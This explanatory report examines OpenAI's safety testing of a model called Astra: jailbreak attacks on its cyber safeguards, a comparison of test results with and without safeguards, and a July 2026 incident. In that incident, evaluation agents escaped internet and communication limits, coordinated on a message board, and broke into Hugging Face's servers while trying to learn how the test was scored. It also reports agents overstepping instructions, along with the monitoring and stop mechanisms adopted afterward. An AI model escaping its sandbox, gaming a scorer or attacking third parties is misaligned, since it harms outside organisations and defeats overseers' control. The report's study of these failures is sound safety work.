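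In biology, OpenAI used a different version of the model for each level of danger. For the High threshold, it tested a model that refuses and counted every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 38 correct to 54 (90%), above the 80% warning level. The adjustment is sensible because it assumes the worst case, in which the model could have correctly answered every question it refused, but it makes the 90% an upper bound rather than Astra's actual score. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI also reported results from a helpful-only version, which stayed below the warning level in each case.

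Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI published the comparison to show that vetted defenders could do their work, and it supports that claim. It does not show that the public can get only 2.4% of the help, and reading it that way would repeat the error of the 2023 method.

OpenAI ran a better version of that method, trying to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on and using ExploitBench to check whether the attacks produced working exploits. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced none, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. A search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations against them. Four outside companies also attacked the safeguards. They got more feedback than a customer would about what was blocking them, but found no jailbreak that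 met OpenAI's severity criteria.

This is the best published evidence of how robust the product is, because it combines a dangerous task with someone trying to get past the protection. Its main weakness is that the amount of effort is unclear. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search used 200,000 GPU-hours, but gives no comparable figure for the outside teams. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio found that a safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also blocked almost 5% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

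OpenAI relied on other measures as well as robustness. A fast classifier checks conversations for dangerous topics and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which can block the answer. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version of Astra, and OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. On this basis, it concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has published only a summary of the Safeguards Report, which includes test results but not the pass marks that version 2 calls for. Some secrecy is reasonable because details could help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking the conclusion.

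In version 2, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. But the material it published in September describes the measures it took for Astra and doesn't set a general standard that the next Critical model would have to meet.

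On 29 September, Astra's conditions of use changed in the way Mowshowitz had in mind, when OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and work through a user's email, messages and other tools. OpenAI kept the model's capability ratings but tested the new product's safeguards separately. In one test, dots had to remember what they were allowed to do across a series of tasks. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks in the middle of the series from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the violations was severe, but a test of Astra on single tasks would have missed the increase.

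## What critics say the tests show about real risk

When a company says that a model is safe to release, it is predicting what people will do with it. The prediction depends on how many people try to cause harm with the model, how often they get past its safeguards, how much its help improves their chances, and how often someone stops them in time. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of the harm the model adds:

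extra successful attacks = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × added chance of success × share whom nobody stops

A test of a model's ability would give the same score in three cases where the risk differs widely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for some crime. Safeguards fail against 5% of them, the model's help raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points, and the police stop half of the crimes that would otherwise succeed. The model then adds 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5 crimes a year. If the company publishes the weights, so that the safeguards block nobody, and the police stop only 20%, the model adds 16 a year. If the weights stay private and only five people a year try, it adds one every 400 years.

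Tests without safeguards give some evidence about the added chance of success, but they measure it only with a comparison group that doesn't have the model. Attacks on the protected product measure how often the safeguards fail, at least against people who attack the way the testers do. Tests of a company's monitoring cover part of the last factor. No test of a model shows how many people will try.

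The formula may overstate the risk because it multiplies averages, and skilled attackers are probably better at getting past safeguards but also need less help. It also counts attacks without weighing their severity, and one pandemic every 400 years would be far worse than 16 frauds a year.

### One result without the other

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a paper for the nonprofit FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued that companies must report tests both with and without safeguards. A model may look safe only because it isn't very capable, in which case nobody knows whether its safeguards would be good enough for its successor. Testing only the safeguards doesn't show how much damage would follow if they failed.

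They found that most companies reported results for a model either with its safeguards or without them, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported dangerous abilities for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google reported only on the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

To show why this mattered, Bowen and colleagues tested four models in two ways. They first measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of multiple-choice questions related to dangerous chemistry but too harmless to set off safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and recorded how often each model complied.

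| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

o1 and GPT-4o would have ranked equally on the knowledge test alone, although GPT-4o was more than three times as likely to comply. The compliance test alone would have grouped o1 with Claude and Gemini, but someone who stole the weights would learn more chemistry from o1 than from those models. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer through OpenAI's servers if the weights stayed secure, but that GPT-4o was a serious concern.

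The comparison is stronger support for their argument than for those verdicts. They had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they used the harmless questions as a substitute for a real test of dangerous ability. They acknowledged that their cut-offs, 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. An accuracy cut-off of 50% would have put Claude in the more capable group. A model can also comply with a request but give an answer that doesn't work.

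All four models are now obsolete, and disclosure has improved. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 system cards include results for helpful-only versions as well as evidence about refusals or other safeguards. But the two kinds of results often come from different tasks, so readers still can't always make the comparison that Bowen and colleagues made.

OpenAI responds that a second score is the wrong thing to ask for, which is why it abandoned its 2023 scorecard. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Bowen and colleagues also want the second test to show whether safeguards survive deliberate attacks. That is closer to OpenAI's current method than to its old one. But Bowen and colleagues disagree with companies that rely on a model's inability to do harm and leave its safeguards untested.

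### Outside access to unguarded models

If a company says its model can't do a task, outsiders who can use only the public product can't check that claim when the model refuses to try. Bowen and colleagues therefore want government AI security institutes to have access, under strict security, to versions of the models without safeguards.

Some outsiders already get such access. OpenAI states in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o before its launch, using versions from different stages of training and safety work. Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), companies that sign agree to let independent evaluators use the versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, as part of monitoring after release.

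Outsiders who can test a model without its safeguards can check the company's capability results. They can't learn from those tests how the company's monitoring works or how many users it has banned, so they can't check its claim about risk.

### Ability is not risk

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more basic objection that facts the model doesn't have often determine whether an answer is harmful. When someone asks for a persuasive email, for example, the model has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They concluded that much of the defence has to happen outside the model, such as in the filters that catch fraudulent email. On this view, neither an ability score nor a refusal rate can establish that a model is safe.

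How companies sell their cyber models supports part of this argument. In May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), Anthropic allowed about 40 organisations to use Mythos, while OpenAI offered one version with stricter safeguards and another with fewer safeguards to companies that applied. Mythos would score the same on an ability test if Anthropic opened it to everyone, but the risk would be very different.

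In cybersecurity, it isn't clear that more ability means more harm, since a flaw has to be found before it can be either exploited or fixed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders a temporary advantage. OpenAI also wants governments to make developers and users secure the systems they control, which is the kind of defence outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

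Another problem is that most biology tests consist of questions, which, as OpenAI concedes, are stand-ins for the real task. To measure added risk directly, researchers would give one group of novices a helpful-only model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how many complete the laboratory work. They would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 5% without the model to 10% with it, at the usual 5% significance level. Question sets are much cheaper, which is probably one reason companies use them so heavily.

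The companies don't claim that a model's abilities alone determine its risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2 of the framework, OpenAI predicted that safety would depend more and more on "real-world safeguards". In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI says it also draws on information unrelated to the particular model and on monitoring after release.

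They also have a good practical reason to begin with ability, because it is the factor they can best measure before anyone uses the model. The number of people who want to start a pandemic is tiny and unknown, and past cases are little help in predicting how many would try if it became easier. Ability also limits how much the other factors matter, since an added chance of zero makes the whole product in the formula zero. The objection therefore mainly weakens claims that a high score means high risk. A well-supported low score is still good evidence of low risk from misuse, subject to the problems of sandbagging and weak elicitation.

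### The break-in at Hugging Face

The formula and the tests built around it assume a person who wants to cause harm. But in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test without being told to.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, with what it described as "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". The internal model did most of the damage. Its agents (copies of the model working separately with tools) were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They got round both restrictions, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

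OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks the models could not solve. The agents rarely gave up, and 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly made up 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other.

Two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 had used an improvised message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They already had a way to work out the hidden strings, but wrongly expected the scorer to check their method.

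METR's account mostly covers 7 to 13 July and leaves out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators relied on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it said so. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR praised OpenAI's openness and thought the arrangement set an excellent precedent. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did, since METR saw unredacted transcripts, but it didn't audit OpenAI's decisions.

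### What the test needed to switch off

The critics' strongest argument is that OpenAI removed more protection than the test required. OpenAI had to reduce the models' refusals to measure their ability, but it could still have monitored them, since a monitor that only observes doesn't affect the score. Even if it had stopped an agent that left the test environment, it would have lost only an invalid result.

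OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated the model. Underestimating it is hard to excuse in a test of hacking ability. The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested frontier models could carry out such an attack. If so, the ability tests had given fair warning of what the models could do, though they had not shown that the models would choose to attack a third party in order to cheat.

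In its September post on Astra, OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. It had found that the ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

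The first result is good evidence that the released product was much less likely to behave this way. The second needs more caution because OpenAI based the estimate on its late-August monitoring system, and during the investigation it had used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was.

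OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model will attack targets that nobody asked it to attack, which ability scores and refusal rates don't measure. The test uses the hardest ExploitGym tasks and decoy targets. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that these figures don't describe normal use.

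### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also says that poor security made the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

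The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also describes an allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. No court has ruled on these claims yet. If the figures are right, outsiders who judged the risk of testing from OpenAI's public reports were missing about two-thirds of the cases.

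OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee, which helps Bonta's argument.

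Some official criticism blurs the difference between testing and release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. The model most responsible was for internal use only, and stronger filters on the public product would not have affected an evaluation that ran without them.

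### OpenAI's changes since August

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for research work and a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the company's first pause in development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and also cited Astra's cyber abilities.

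The most important change for testing is that OpenAI now requires monitoring of every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took days after their first messages to reach Hugging Face's servers, but a faster attack could be over by then. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

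By November OpenAI had moved towards automatic stops. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the company trains models without an internet connection and uses a monitor that halts training if a model gets online anyway. Once someone gives the order, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

These measures answer much of the criticism, because they let OpenAI keep testing with refusals reduced while it watches and contains the model. But they are not yet part of the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 (April 2025) requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so it didn't cover the model behind the break-in. In August, OpenAI promised to extend the framework across training and deployment. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on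 a framework to codify its new training practices. No new version appears in the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release, but version 2 still appeared to be in force in early December.
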